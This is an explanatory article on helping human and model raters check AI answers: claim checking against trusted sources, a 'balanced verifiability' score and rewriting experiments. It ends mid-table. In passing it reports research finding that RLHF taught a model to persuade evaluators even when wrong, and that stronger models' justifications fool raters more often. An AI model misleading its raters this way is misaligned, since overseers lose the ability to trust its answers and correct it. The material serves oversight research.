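# Rewriting AI answers with a trusted source so that human raters can check the facts

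## Why human raters struggle to check factual answers

People use language models, programs that generate text, to answer factual questions, and the answers are sometimes wrong. The companies and researchers who build these models therefore hire people, called raters, to judge the answers. A second model can do this job more cheaply and is also called a rater, but human and model raters do not always behave alike. Along with its answer, a model usually gives a justification, meaning the explanation or reasoning shown to the reader, not any hidden reasoning. One family of methods tries to make the rater's job easier by using a program to check the answer against an outside source and rewrite it before the rater sees it.

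A hypothetical example shows why a rater might want help. Someone asks a model where the Australian Parliament sat before it moved to Canberra in 1927, and the model answers Sydney. Its justification is that New South Wales was the oldest of the colonies that federated in 1901, that Sydney was its capital, that the new constitution required the national capital to be in New South Wales, and that Parliament therefore met in Sydney until Canberra was ready. The first three claims are true, but the last is false. The section of the constitution that required the capital to be in New South Wales also required Parliament to sit in Melbourne in the meantime, and it did. The rater accepts the answer because the justification sounds right and they know nothing about Australian history and have only the model's text to go on.

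### Where the rater's judgment goes

One use of human ratings is evaluation, in which a developer collects a model's answers to a set of questions and reports the share that raters accept. Suppose the model answers 70% of questions correctly, and raters accept 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The reported accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60, or about 85%. If the model's prose improves so that raters accept 80% of the wrong answers, the reported accuracy rises to about 91%, even though the model still answers only 70% of questions correctly.

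The other use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. The developers then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its answers get higher predicted scores. A rater's mistake does more damage in training than in evaluation, because training pushes the model towards whatever the rater approved. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good.

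*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an imperfect reward made a model better at persuading evaluators even where it was wrong. The researchers also trained the model on a question-answering task with a reward given if and only if its answer was correct. Its answers improved, but human approval barely rose, because the training hadn't improved the explanations, and raters who found them unconvincing tended to choose the "unsure" option. Even a perfect reward for correctness therefore doesn't give raters a way to see that an answer is correct.

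### How often models and raters get facts wrong

Current models still make many factual errors. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The company has since removed the questions that had become too easy. On the revised set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the most accurate model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46. Under the scoring rule published for the original test (Artificial Analysis, 2025), a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero. Fable 5.1 therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly (68 minus 46), roughly twice the share on which it abstained.

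Models can give fewer wrong answers by abstaining. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reports. But its net score was outside the top three, so, calculating from the published figures, it got at most about half of the questions right. The questions are hard by design, so 22% is surely too high an estimate for everyday use, but it's still a lot of wrong answers for somebody to catch.

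Jain and colleagues asked 475 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The participants could search the web but had no AI assistant. Their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several raters per sentence raised that to 80.6%. Some of the shortfall reflects uncertainty, since the researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a mistake. The researchers also took the true labels from other human raters, whom they considered high-quality but who may have made some mistakes too. Participants rated about 25 sentences an hour, or a little over two minutes per sentence, and a full answer can run to ten or twenty sentences.

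Human raters struggle partly because they lack the relevant knowledge. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had participants answer 100 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. Four participants averaged 57% unaided. The researchers excluded a fifth, who scored 84%, because their experiment needed people without that knowledge, so the 57% describes only non-experts. Their scores are still relevant to rating, because no one is a specialist in all 42 topics of a test like AA-Omniscience.

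### Why a fact is harder to check than a sum

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 398. A rater who can add will find the mistake, because 340 and 68 make 408. Everything needed for the check is on the page. (This isn't true of all mathematics. A proof may lean on a theorem that the rater has never met.)

The Sydney answer has no such flaw. Its four claims are consistent with each other, just as they would be if Parliament really had met in Sydney. Checking for internal consistency catches some factual errors, such as a death date earlier than the birth date, but most false statements of fact are coherent. To reject one, the rater needs outside information, either from memory or from a source.

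Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, offer this difference as a hypothesis to explain one of their results. They study error verifiability, which is how well a justification lets a rater tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, and their score counts wrong answers as much as right ones. With models as the raters, a rewriting method that compared several of a model's own answers improved the score on mathematics but gave no consistent gain on factual questions. They suggest that a factual justification breaks down into separate claims, each of which still needs checking after the comparison.

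A rater without outside information has to judge an answer by indirect signs, such as whether the model gives it consistently. Bowman and colleagues discuss a group of non-clinicians who try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting any doctor or medical text. The model has learned more medical research than any one clinician, but also many claims that are outdated, debunked or made up by strangers on the internet. The group might accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. This would help in some cases but fail when a mistake is common enough for the model to repeat it every time.

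### Explanations help when they make checking easier

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that a fuller or clearer explanation usually won't solve this problem. They consider cases where an AI system recommends an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. Researchers hope that the two together will do better than either alone, which they call complementary performance, but this mostly doesn't happen. Instead, explanations often lead people to over-rely on the system, following it where it is wrong and where they would have done better by themselves. On Fok and Weld's account, an explanation improves the decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the recommendation is correct.

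The clearest example is a maze, where the system has to say whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If it only answers "yes", the person can either trust it blindly or solve the maze from scratch, and in both cases the two together do no better than the stronger one alone. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it in a few seconds, because checking a path takes time in proportion to its length, while finding one takes a long search. The drawing can only confirm a "yes", since a drawn path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

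A person who can check a system's answers perfectly keeps the correct ones and solves the remaining problems unaided. If the system is right with probability *a* and the person working alone is right with probability *h*, together they are right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*. In Fok and Weld's example, the system is right only 10% of the time and the person 80%, and together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, so even a system that is usually wrong can help if the person can recognise its correct answers.

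Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments and classify them by whether the explanation allowed verification. It did in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Four of these involved answering questions, including the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, whose participants could question the model in conversation, and the fifth involved mazes. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification. Of these, 21 showed no complementary performance, and in the remaining three, people did just as well with only the system's recommendation and its confidence.

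The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the outcomes had been published, and the tasks differed in many other ways. A study that varied only the ease of checking on the same task would be better evidence. Still, it is hard to see how an explanation could help someone catch a mistake without giving them a way to notice it.

Fok and Weld compare two explanations that both highlight passages of text. The first supports the answer to a factual question. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, the system answers Ulm and highlights words from a trusted source that give Ulm as his birthplace. Reading those words is enough to check the answer. In the second, the system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. Reading the praise isn't enough to check the classification, which is wrong because the reviewer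 ends by calling the film terrible. The praise is a credible reason for the system's bad decision, so highlighting it makes the decision look better than it is.

The Sydney justification is like the film review. Reading it doesn't help the rater determine where Parliament sat. A real quotation from the constitution would let the rater check the answer, just as the passage about Ulm does for Einstein's birthplace. But if the model invented the quotation, the rater would be worse off than without one.

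### From claims to a rewritten answer

Methods that show raters outside information follow roughly the same process. A program, usually a language model, splits the answer into claims that can each be checked separately. It then checks the claims against a trusted source, which may be a collection of documents, web search results or a stronger model. The program treats this source as correct, though the source may be wrong. The program then rewrites the answer, and the rater judges the answer with the new text in view. For the Sydney answer, the check should pass three claims and flag the one about where Parliament met.

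The rewriter then has three options. It can add visible notes, keeping the sentence about Sydney but noting beside it that Parliament in fact sat in Melbourne. It can silently correct the answer, changing "Sydney" to "Melbourne" without marking the change. Or it can attach evidence, here the relevant words of the constitution, and let the rater draw the conclusion.

The choice affects what the rater does. A visible note usually carries a verdict, meaning a checker's stated judgment that a claim is correct, incorrect or not verifiable, and the rater may just adopt it. Attached evidence carries no verdict, so the rater has to read it and judge the claim. With a silent correction, the rater sees a true statement and approves it, which is fine for a reader who only wants to know about Australia but doesn't tell a developer whether the model was right. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by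 requiring the rewriting to keep the original final answer, though it may change the justification.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

Researchers ask whether a rewrite is faithful, but they use the word in different ways. A rewrite can be faithful to the original answer, meaning that it keeps the answer's content and intent, which is usually called preservation. It can also be faithful to the source, meaning that an identified source supports the text, which is called attribution. In research on explanations, "faithful" most often means that a justification accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

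When a rater has one answer to judge, it matters little whether the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Fok and Weld point out that people often solve a problem by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. Such a justification misdescribes how they reached the answer, but it is still useful if a listener can check it. A printout of all the numerical weights of a large linear model would be an entirely faithful explanation, but no rater could use it. Faithfulness is more useful to a developer who wants to fix a model or predict where it will fail next.

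Rewriting involves both preservation (keeping what the model wrote) and attribution (supporting it with the source). These rarely conflict when the original answer is correct, because the rewriter can add support without changing the content. When the answer is wrong, as in the Sydney example, the rewriter must either keep the claim and depart from the source, or follow the source and change or openly contradict the claim.

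## Measuring whether an explanation helps a rater judge the answer

A developer choosing between visible notes, silent corrections and attached evidence needs to know which helps raters most. The developer can show raters each version and count how often they judge the answer correctly, but this count can rise even when raters get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right on 90% of questions, a rater who accepts every answer without reading it is also right 90% of the time. Any text that makes raters more willing to accept answers will therefore tend to look helpful.

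*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received advice from an AI system, with or without an explanation in ordinary language. The researchers measured how often people followed right advice and overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised this overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The researchers warn against taking the higher score as a sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

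Zhu and colleagues propose a score called balanced verifiability, or v_bal, which doesn't go up when raters simply become more willing to accept answers.

### Two verdicts and four groups

The score needs two verdicts on every answer. In the answer-only condition, a rater sees the question and the final answer and judges whether the answer is correct. In the answer-plus-justification condition, a rater also sees the justification. The answer-only verdict is meant to show how hard the answer is to judge without help. If a rater would have judged it correctly anyway, the justification deserves little credit for a correct verdict.

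Each answer then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is correct and whether the answer-only verdict was right:

- **Wrongly accepted:** the answer is wrong, and the answer-only rater accepted it.
- **Rightly rejected:** the answer is wrong, and the answer-only rater rejected it.
- **Wrongly rejected:** the answer is correct, and the answer-only rater rejected it.
- **Rightly accepted:** the answer is correct, and the answer-only rater accepted it.

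Suppose a rater sees only the question about the Australian Parliament and the answer "Sydney". If the rater accepts the answer, it goes into the wrongly accepted group, and a good justification would have to change the verdict. If the rater remembers Melbourne and rejects the answer, it goes into the rightly rejected group, and the justification only has to leave the verdict unchanged.

In symbols, let *G* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let *c*₀ be 1 if the answer-only verdict is right and 0 if it isn't, and let *c*ⱼ be the same for the verdict with the justification. The score for a group is the share of its answers that raters judge correctly with the justification in view. For the wrongly accepted group, this is

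v_FP = E[*c*ⱼ | *G* = 0, *c*₀ = 0],

where E means the average and the bar means "among answers for which". Balanced verifiability is the plain average of the four group scores:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4.

The subscripts stand for false positive, true negative, false negative and true positive, and they describe the answer-only verdict. The scores v_FP and v_FN are the rater's accuracy on answers that began as false positives and false negatives, respectively. Higher is therefore better for both, unlike for false-positive and false-negative rates.

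### A worked example

Zhu and colleagues published the four group scores for Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model, on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. The figures are averages over three other models that acted as raters (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). The last two columns show what two careless raters would score.

| Group | Answer | Answer-only verdict | Tulu3.1-8B on MMLU | Rater who accepts everything | Rater who repeats the answer-only verdict |
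|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly accepted (FP) | Wrong | Accept | 0.397 | 0 | 0 |
| Rightly rejected (TN) | Wrong | Reject | 0.796 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrongly rejected (FN) | Correct | Reject | 0.517 | 1 | 0 |
| Rightly accepted (TP) | Correct | Accept | 0.918 | 1 | 1 |
| Average (v_bal) | | | 0.657 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For Tulu, the average is (0.397 + 0.796 + 0.517 + 0.918) / 4 = 0.657. The raters did worst on wrong answers that the answer-only verdict had accepted, rejecting only about 40% of them after reading the justification. They rejected about 80% of the wrong answers that the answer-only verdict had also rejected. Of the correct answers, they accepted about half of those that the answer-only verdict had rejected and about 92% of the rest.

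A rater who accepts every answer averages 0.5, because they are right on the two groups of correct answers and wrong on the two groups of incorrect ones. A rater who ignores the justification and repeats the answer-only verdict also averages 0.5, because that verdict is by definition right in two groups and wrong in the other two.

Any rater who ignores the justification's content and relies only on the answer-only verdict scores 0.5. Suppose the rater accepts a share *s* of the answers that the answer-only verdict accepted and a share *t* of those it rejected. The four group scores are 1 − *s*, 1 − *t*, *t* and *s*, which add up to 2 for any *s* and *t*, so the average is always 0.5. A justification that makes the rater more willing to accept good and bad answers alike raises *s* and *t* but doesn't change the score.

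### How closely model raters resemble people

Zhu and colleagues used models as raters because they considered it infeasible to collect human judgments at the scale they needed. To test whether models were a fair substitute, they ran a study with 19 undergraduates and 40 answers to competition-level mathematics problems from MATH500. The students had to pass a screening test in which they judged six model answers and located any errors. Each student then judged eight answers with the justification and eight without, and never saw the same problem twice. They had at most four minutes for each verdict and no calculator or scratch paper, and more accurate students earned more.

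The three model raters judged the same 40 answers, both with an immediate verdict and after writing out some reasoning. The researchers compared their verdicts with the students' using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Without the justification, kappa was 0.065 for immediate verdicts and 0.481 after reasoning. With the justification, it was 0.501 for immediate verdicts and 0.488 after reasoning. The researchers therefore used reasoning for the answer-only condition and immediate verdicts for the condition with justifications in all their later measurements, including the Tulu figures above.

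Zhu and colleagues describe the agreement between humans and models as high, but a kappa of about 0.5 is moderate by the usual conventions. If two raters each accept half of the answers, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 75% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

Much of this agreement also follows from accuracy alone, because two raters who are both usually right will usually agree, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Without justifications, the students were right 83.6% of the time, and the models, after reasoning, 85.0%. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.836 × 0.850 + 0.164 × 0.150, or 73.5%, of the judgments. Assuming that each accepted about half of the answers, that gives a kappa of (0.735 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.47, nearly the same as the reported 0.481. With justifications, the same calculation gives 0.43, compared with a reported 0.501. So the models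 were about as accurate as the students, but these figures are little evidence that the same bad justifications fool both. Developers who want a model rater to predict which texts will mislead people need it to be fooled by the same justifications as people are.

Zhu and colleagues don't report how often two students agreed with each other, or a balanced verifiability score for the students. The agreement rate would help, since we can hardly expect models to match people better than people match one another.

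The students' own accuracy was 0.836 without justifications and 0.809 with them. Zhu and colleagues infer that justifications add little for people who can already judge the answer, and can even hurt. The first claim is plausible, but there is very little evidence for the second. Each condition had only about 150 judgments, so the gap amounts to about four judgments and could easily be chance.

The study also tested only mathematics, not factual questions. The students could often work out the answer themselves, which is presumably why they did so well without justifications, but raters can't work out a fact that way. Model raters may also be less like people on factual questions, because they learned many facts in training and can check some claims from memory that a typical human rater could not. A model rater that rejects the Sydney answer may simply know about Melbourne, so its verdict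 is weak evidence of how an ordinary person would react to the same justification.

### Checking an answer or copying a verdict

Suppose that a checking program prints "this answer is correct" or "this answer is incorrect" below every justification, and that it is right with probability *p* in each of the four groups. A rater who copies the verdict without reading anything else is also right with probability *p* in each group, so the rater's average score across the groups is *p*, or 0.9 if the checker is right 90% of the time.

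Another rater might reach 0.9 by reading a quotation from the constitution and seeing that it names Melbourne. The two scores are identical, though only one of these raters has checked the answer, so the score doesn't show whether a text lets raters check the answer or just tells them the verdict. This limit is important for the methods covered here because oracle-rephrase, the rewriting method that Zhu and colleagues propose for factual questions, writes a stronger model's objections into the justification.

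A rater who copies a checker that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but the developer could get the same verdicts directly from the checker without paying a rater. The reason for having a rater, especially a human one, is to catch some of the checker's mistakes in the other 10%, and a rater who copies the checker catches none of them.

An experiment could show whether a rater checks the verdicts or copies them by inserting some false verdicts and measuring the rater's accuracy on those answers alone. A rater who copies would misjudge all of those answers, while a rater who checks would judge at least some correctly.

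### What else can move the score

The 0.5 baseline assumes that a rater who ignores the justification repeats the answer-only verdict. A rater who instead thinks about each question afresh, and is right 80% of the time regardless of the answer-only verdict, would score 0.8 without any help from the justification. This may happen a little in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, because the same model gives its answer-only verdict after reasoning and its verdict with the justification immediately, and the two can differ for reasons unrelated to the justification. The problem would be worse with human raters, because they remember answers they have already judged, so the two verdicts would normally have to come from different people.

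For this reason a single score is hard to interpret, and it is safer to compare scores before and after a rewrite. If the rewrite changes the justification but keeps the final answer, the answer-only verdicts don't change, and every answer stays in its group. The raters' own knowledge then affects both scores in roughly the same way, so the difference between them is mostly due to the text.

A score above 0.5 also doesn't mean that raters became more accurate overall. For example, a rater might judge 84 of 100 answers correctly without the justification. If the justification corrects 40% of the rater's mistaken verdicts and reverses 10% of the right ones, at the same rates for correct and wrong answers, balanced verifiability is (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.65. But the rater now judges only 0.4 × 16 + 0.9 × 84 = 82 answers correctly, two fewer than before. The score weights the four groups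 equally, so the 16 answers the rater first misjudged count as much as the other 84. That is reasonable for studying how justifications work on hard cases. A developer deciding whether to show justifications should also look at ordinary accuracy and the four group scores.

### Why stronger models score lower

Stronger models often do worse on this measure. On MMLU, the small model OLMo2-7B answered 56% of the questions correctly and scored 0.654, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 answered 83% correctly and scored 0.563. DeepSeek-V3's higher score on correct answers made up for only part of its much lower score on wrong ones. When the answer-only verdict was to accept a wrong answer, raters who saw DeepSeek-V3's justification rejected the answer only 5% of the time, compared with 48% for OLMo2-7B. When the answer-only verdict was to reject a wrong answer, raters still rejected it 28% of the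 time with DeepSeek-V3's justification and 84% with OLMo2-7B's. When the answer-only verdict was to reject a correct answer, raters accepted it 93% of the time with DeepSeek-V3's justification and about 40% with OLMo2-7B's.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models become more persuasive as they become more capable, without their errors becoming easier to detect. This may well be right, but the two models did not get the same questions wrong. A weak model gets easy questions wrong, and raters can often spot those errors. The errors of a model that answers 83% of questions correctly are more likely to be on obscure or confusing questions, which raters would struggle to judge regardless of the justification.

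Grouping answers by the answer-only verdict is meant to deal with differences in difficulty, but it sorts them into only two groups. A rater who knows that an answer is wrong and one who guesses that it is wrong both put it in the rightly rejected group, and the one who guessed is much easier to persuade otherwise. If more of the right verdicts on DeepSeek-V3's errors were guesses, its score would be lower even if its justifications were equally informative. Still, guessing seems unlikely to explain all of the drop from 84% to 28%.

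A cleaner test would use questions where a weak and a strong model give the same wrong answer, and compare how often raters reject that answer after reading each model's justification. The pattern isn't universal. On MATH500, Llama 4 Maverick answered 90% of the problems correctly and had the highest score of the seven models, 0.833.

Very accurate models are also difficult to score. Qwen3 answered 98% of the MATH500 problems correctly, so the 2% it got wrong determined half of its score. Even for less accurate models, the score varies between measurements. Zhu and colleagues report 0.657 for Tulu3.1-8B on MMLU in one table and 0.648 in another. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the same model scores 0.757, 0.788 and 0.839 in three tables, all for its original justifications. The largest gap is 0.082, bigger than many of the changes they report from rewriting. Comparisons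 of rewritten and original text may be more stable, since they use the same answers, but a difference of one or two hundredths between models means very little.

### Plausible, supported and still wrong

Older evaluations of factual answers mostly recorded what raters thought of the text. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether answers from GopherCite, a model that quotes web pages as evidence, were plausible and supported. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question, and supported if the quoted evidence was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true.

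Plausibility has little to do with correctness. "Sydney" is a plausible but wrong answer to the question about the Australian Parliament. Most wrong answers that cause trouble are plausible, because raters would reject implausible ones at once.

Support is much closer to what a rater needs, and the instructions for it were strict. Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any further information to be convinced, or if they happened to know it was false. But the judgment still depends on what convinces the rater. Suppose the Sydney answer came with a genuine quotation saying that Parliament has met in Macquarie Street, Sydney, since the nineteenth century. This is true of the state parliament of New South Wales. A rater who doesn't notice this distinction will mark the answer as supported, and it will count as a success. Menick and colleagues warn that not all claims supported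 by evidence are true, and that their models could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

Balanced verifiability would instead count the rater's acceptance in the Macquarie Street case as a mistake, because the researchers know the answer is wrong. This measure requires an answer key, while researchers can collect support ratings for any question, including one whose answer they don't know.

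Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use "verifiability" in a different sense, taken from Wikipedia, in which a response is verifiable if sources support what it says. They measure citation recall, the share of statements that the citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Their human annotators judged support using a test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), which is roughly whether one could truthfully put "according to this source" in front of the statement.

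Four commercial search engines from early 2023 did poorly by this standard, with citations fully supporting 51.5% of their sentences. The measure is useful because a reader can't confirm a statement from a citation that doesn't contain it. But a citation can pass the test even when the source is wrong. If a travel blog says that the federal Parliament met in Sydney, then "according to this blog, it met in Sydney" is true, and the answer counts as fully supported. The scores also don't show whether a reader would open the page or what they would conclude from it.

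Liu and colleagues also had annotators rate how helpful and informative each response seemed. Engines whose responses seemed more useful tended to have lower citation precision, with a correlation of −0.96. The researchers suggest that some engines copied closely from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but filled the responses with less relevant text. A rater's impression that an answer is helpful therefore can't replace checking its sources.

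### Measures of when people follow advice

Research on AI advice comes closer to measuring balanced verifiability, since it usually compares people's decisions with the truth. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the system. Agreement alone is of little use here because it rises whether the advice people accept is right or wrong.

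About half of the experiments used a pair of more detailed measures from work by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023. The person decides alone, sees the system's advice and then decides again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of those where the person began wrong and the advice was right.
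- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person stays right, out of those where the person began right and the advice was wrong.

These correspond only roughly to the wrongly rejected and rightly rejected groups, because the answer-only rater has already seen the model's answer, whereas the person in these experiments makes the first decision without it.

Neither measure covers a person who starts out wrong and then gets wrong advice. This omission makes some sense in studies of advice, because such a person often already agrees with the system and has no disagreement to resolve. But for raters, it excludes the wrongly accepted group, which includes answers like the Sydney one. Raters of Tulu's MMLU answers did worst in this group, yet a method that improved only those verdicts would score no better on either measure.

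A simpler approach is to report how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports both rates for high-school graduates who judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What the participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
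|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues call one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. Their results are a little more favorable than that, since these explanations raised acceptance of correct answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. Arguments on both sides did better, with the lowest acceptance of wrong answers of the study's five conditions. Showing the model's full reasoning produced about the same gap between acceptance of correct and wrong answers, 21.0 points, but it raised acceptance of correct answers to 75.0% while acceptance of wrong ones stayed at 54.0%. Each condition had only 25 participants, who judged four wrong answers each, so a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from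 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance.

Like balanced verifiability, the difference in the last column does not reward raters who accept everything, because their difference is zero. But raters who already know the answer would show a large difference with any explanation or none. Palod and colleagues dealt with this by choosing problems that their participants probably could not solve.

Balanced verifiability controls for the rater's verdict on the answer alone by comparing acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers separately among those the answer-only rater accepted and those it rejected. For Tulu on MMLU, when the answer-only rater had accepted the answer, raters with the justification accepted 91.8% of the correct answers and 60.3% of the wrong ones, a difference of 31.5 points. When the answer-only rater had rejected it, they accepted 51.7% and 20.4%, a difference of 31.3 points.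 Adding half the average difference to 0.5 gives the same 0.657. This control requires an additional verdict on every answer, which takes little effort with model raters but roughly doubles the work with human ones.

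## Rewriting an answer without an outside source

A developer could start by having a model rewrite the justification more clearly. This needs no search engine, document collection or stronger model, and it might be enough if raters missed errors mainly because the text was hard to follow. Zhu and colleagues tested several such rewrites on answers from three small open models (Llama3.1-8B, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B). They drew 200 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks (MATH500 and GSM8K) and two factual knowledge benchmarks (MMLU and TruthfulQA). TruthfulQA collects questions that models tend to answer confidently but wrongly, often by repeating popular misconceptions. Tulu3.1-8B rewrote all the justifications, and the raters were again three other models.

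### Changing only the style

The researchers tried three styles. The structured rewrite breaks a justification into numbered steps, each with one calculation, claim or deduction. The professional rewrite uses formal language, consistent terms and explicit connectives such as "therefore". The simplified rewrite cuts repetition and filler but keeps every step.

The table gives the change in balanced verifiability for each rewrite. Each cell lists the changes for Llama, Tulu and OLMo2, in that order. The last row is for reflect-and-rephrase, which also compares the answer with other samples.

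| Rewrite | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | +0.012, −0.010, +0.030 | −0.047, −0.030, −0.017 | +0.037, +0.002, +0.013 | +0.022, +0.013, −0.014 |
| Professional | +0.028, −0.003, +0.026 | −0.040, −0.023, −0.015 | +0.029, +0.009, +0.019 | +0.009, −0.004, −0.011 |
| Simplified | +0.002, −0.017, +0.020 | −0.080, −0.059, −0.058 | +0.043, 0.000, +0.002 | +0.026, +0.002, −0.011 |
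| Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.040, +0.024, +0.061 | +0.027, +0.048, +0.083 | +0.036, 0.000, +0.006 | +0.007, −0.069, −0.027 |

On GSM8K, every style lowered every model's score. Most of the loss came from wrong answers that raters had accepted without help. Raters then rejected 56% of those answers when shown Llama's original justifications, but only 37% when shown the simplified ones. On the factual benchmarks, the changes were small and mixed, and only Llama had gains above 0.02.

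Averaging three model raters removes less of the noise in such small changes than averaging three independent raters would, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which made the ten equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. At the same correlation, three raters would be equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.21), or about two, independent raters.

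A small change in the score can hide larger changes within groups of answers. When raters saw Tulu's TruthfulQA answers in numbered steps, they accepted 17 percentage points more of the correct answers they had rejected unaided. They also rejected fewer wrong answers, by 6 points among those they had accepted unaided and 10 points among those they had rejected unaided. The steps mostly made raters more willing to accept answers, and the score rose by only 0.013.

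Changing the style of a factual answer does little to help raters check it. The false claim about Sydney could be rewritten as "Step 4: Parliament therefore met in Sydney until Canberra was ready", which is clearer but no easier to check.

### Why layout helped people find mathematical errors

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, got a much better result by changing only the presentation. They showed 125 undergraduates worked solutions to GSM8K problems, either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive formats (step-by-step text, pseudocode or a graph). All three put a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

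| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error that the researchers had inserted, so a student who rejected all ten would have scored 90% in the first column, higher than the score for any of the formats. The second column is better evidence, because a student can't locate the faulty step just by assuming there is one. The graph raised the score in that column by 19 points.

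This is compatible with the poor results from stylistic rewriting, even though both experiments used GSM8K. Zhou and colleagues' formats kept the content fixed and helped students compare each step with the numbers in the problem. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a small model rewrote the sentences and may have removed the awkward wording that made errors noticeable. The raters also differed. A good layout saves effort for a person, who gets tired, loses track of a number and scrolls back to find it, whereas a model rater processes the whole text regardless of layout.

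More importantly, the students had everything they needed on the page, while a rater of the Sydney answer would still need outside information.

Better presentation does not always make people more discerning, either. In an experiment in *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, some with the supporting facts highlighted. The highlights cut checking time by nearly 25% and helped students recognise correct answers, but also made them more likely to believe an answer was correct.

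### Comparing an answer with other samples

Reflect-and-rephrase gives the rater something that wasn't in the original justification. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a developer can ask it the same question several times and get different answers. The method uses these extra samples in two steps:

1. **Reflect.** The rewriter compares the original answer with the alternatives, notes where they disagree, and judges which reasoning seems more reliable and how likely the original is to be right.
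2. **Rephrase.** The rewriter revises the justification using this analysis. It marks likely errors and states doubtful steps tentatively, but keeps the final answer and doesn't mention the alternatives.

Suppose the original answer to 17 × 24 is 398 and most of the alternatives are 408. The analysis should trace the difference to the addition, and the new justification should cast doubt on that step so that the rater knows to check it.

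The next table breaks down the method's gains in mathematics and its mixed results on factual questions. It gives the change in raters' accuracy within each group, again in the order Llama, Tulu, OLMo2.

| Benchmark | Wrongly accepted | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Rightly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +0.114, +0.066, +0.056 | +0.113, +0.046, +0.007 | −0.050, −0.011, +0.107 | −0.019, −0.005, +0.073 |
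| GSM8K | +0.071, +0.182, +0.168 | +0.024, −0.031, +0.025 | +0.001, +0.033, +0.087 | +0.012, +0.008, +0.054 |
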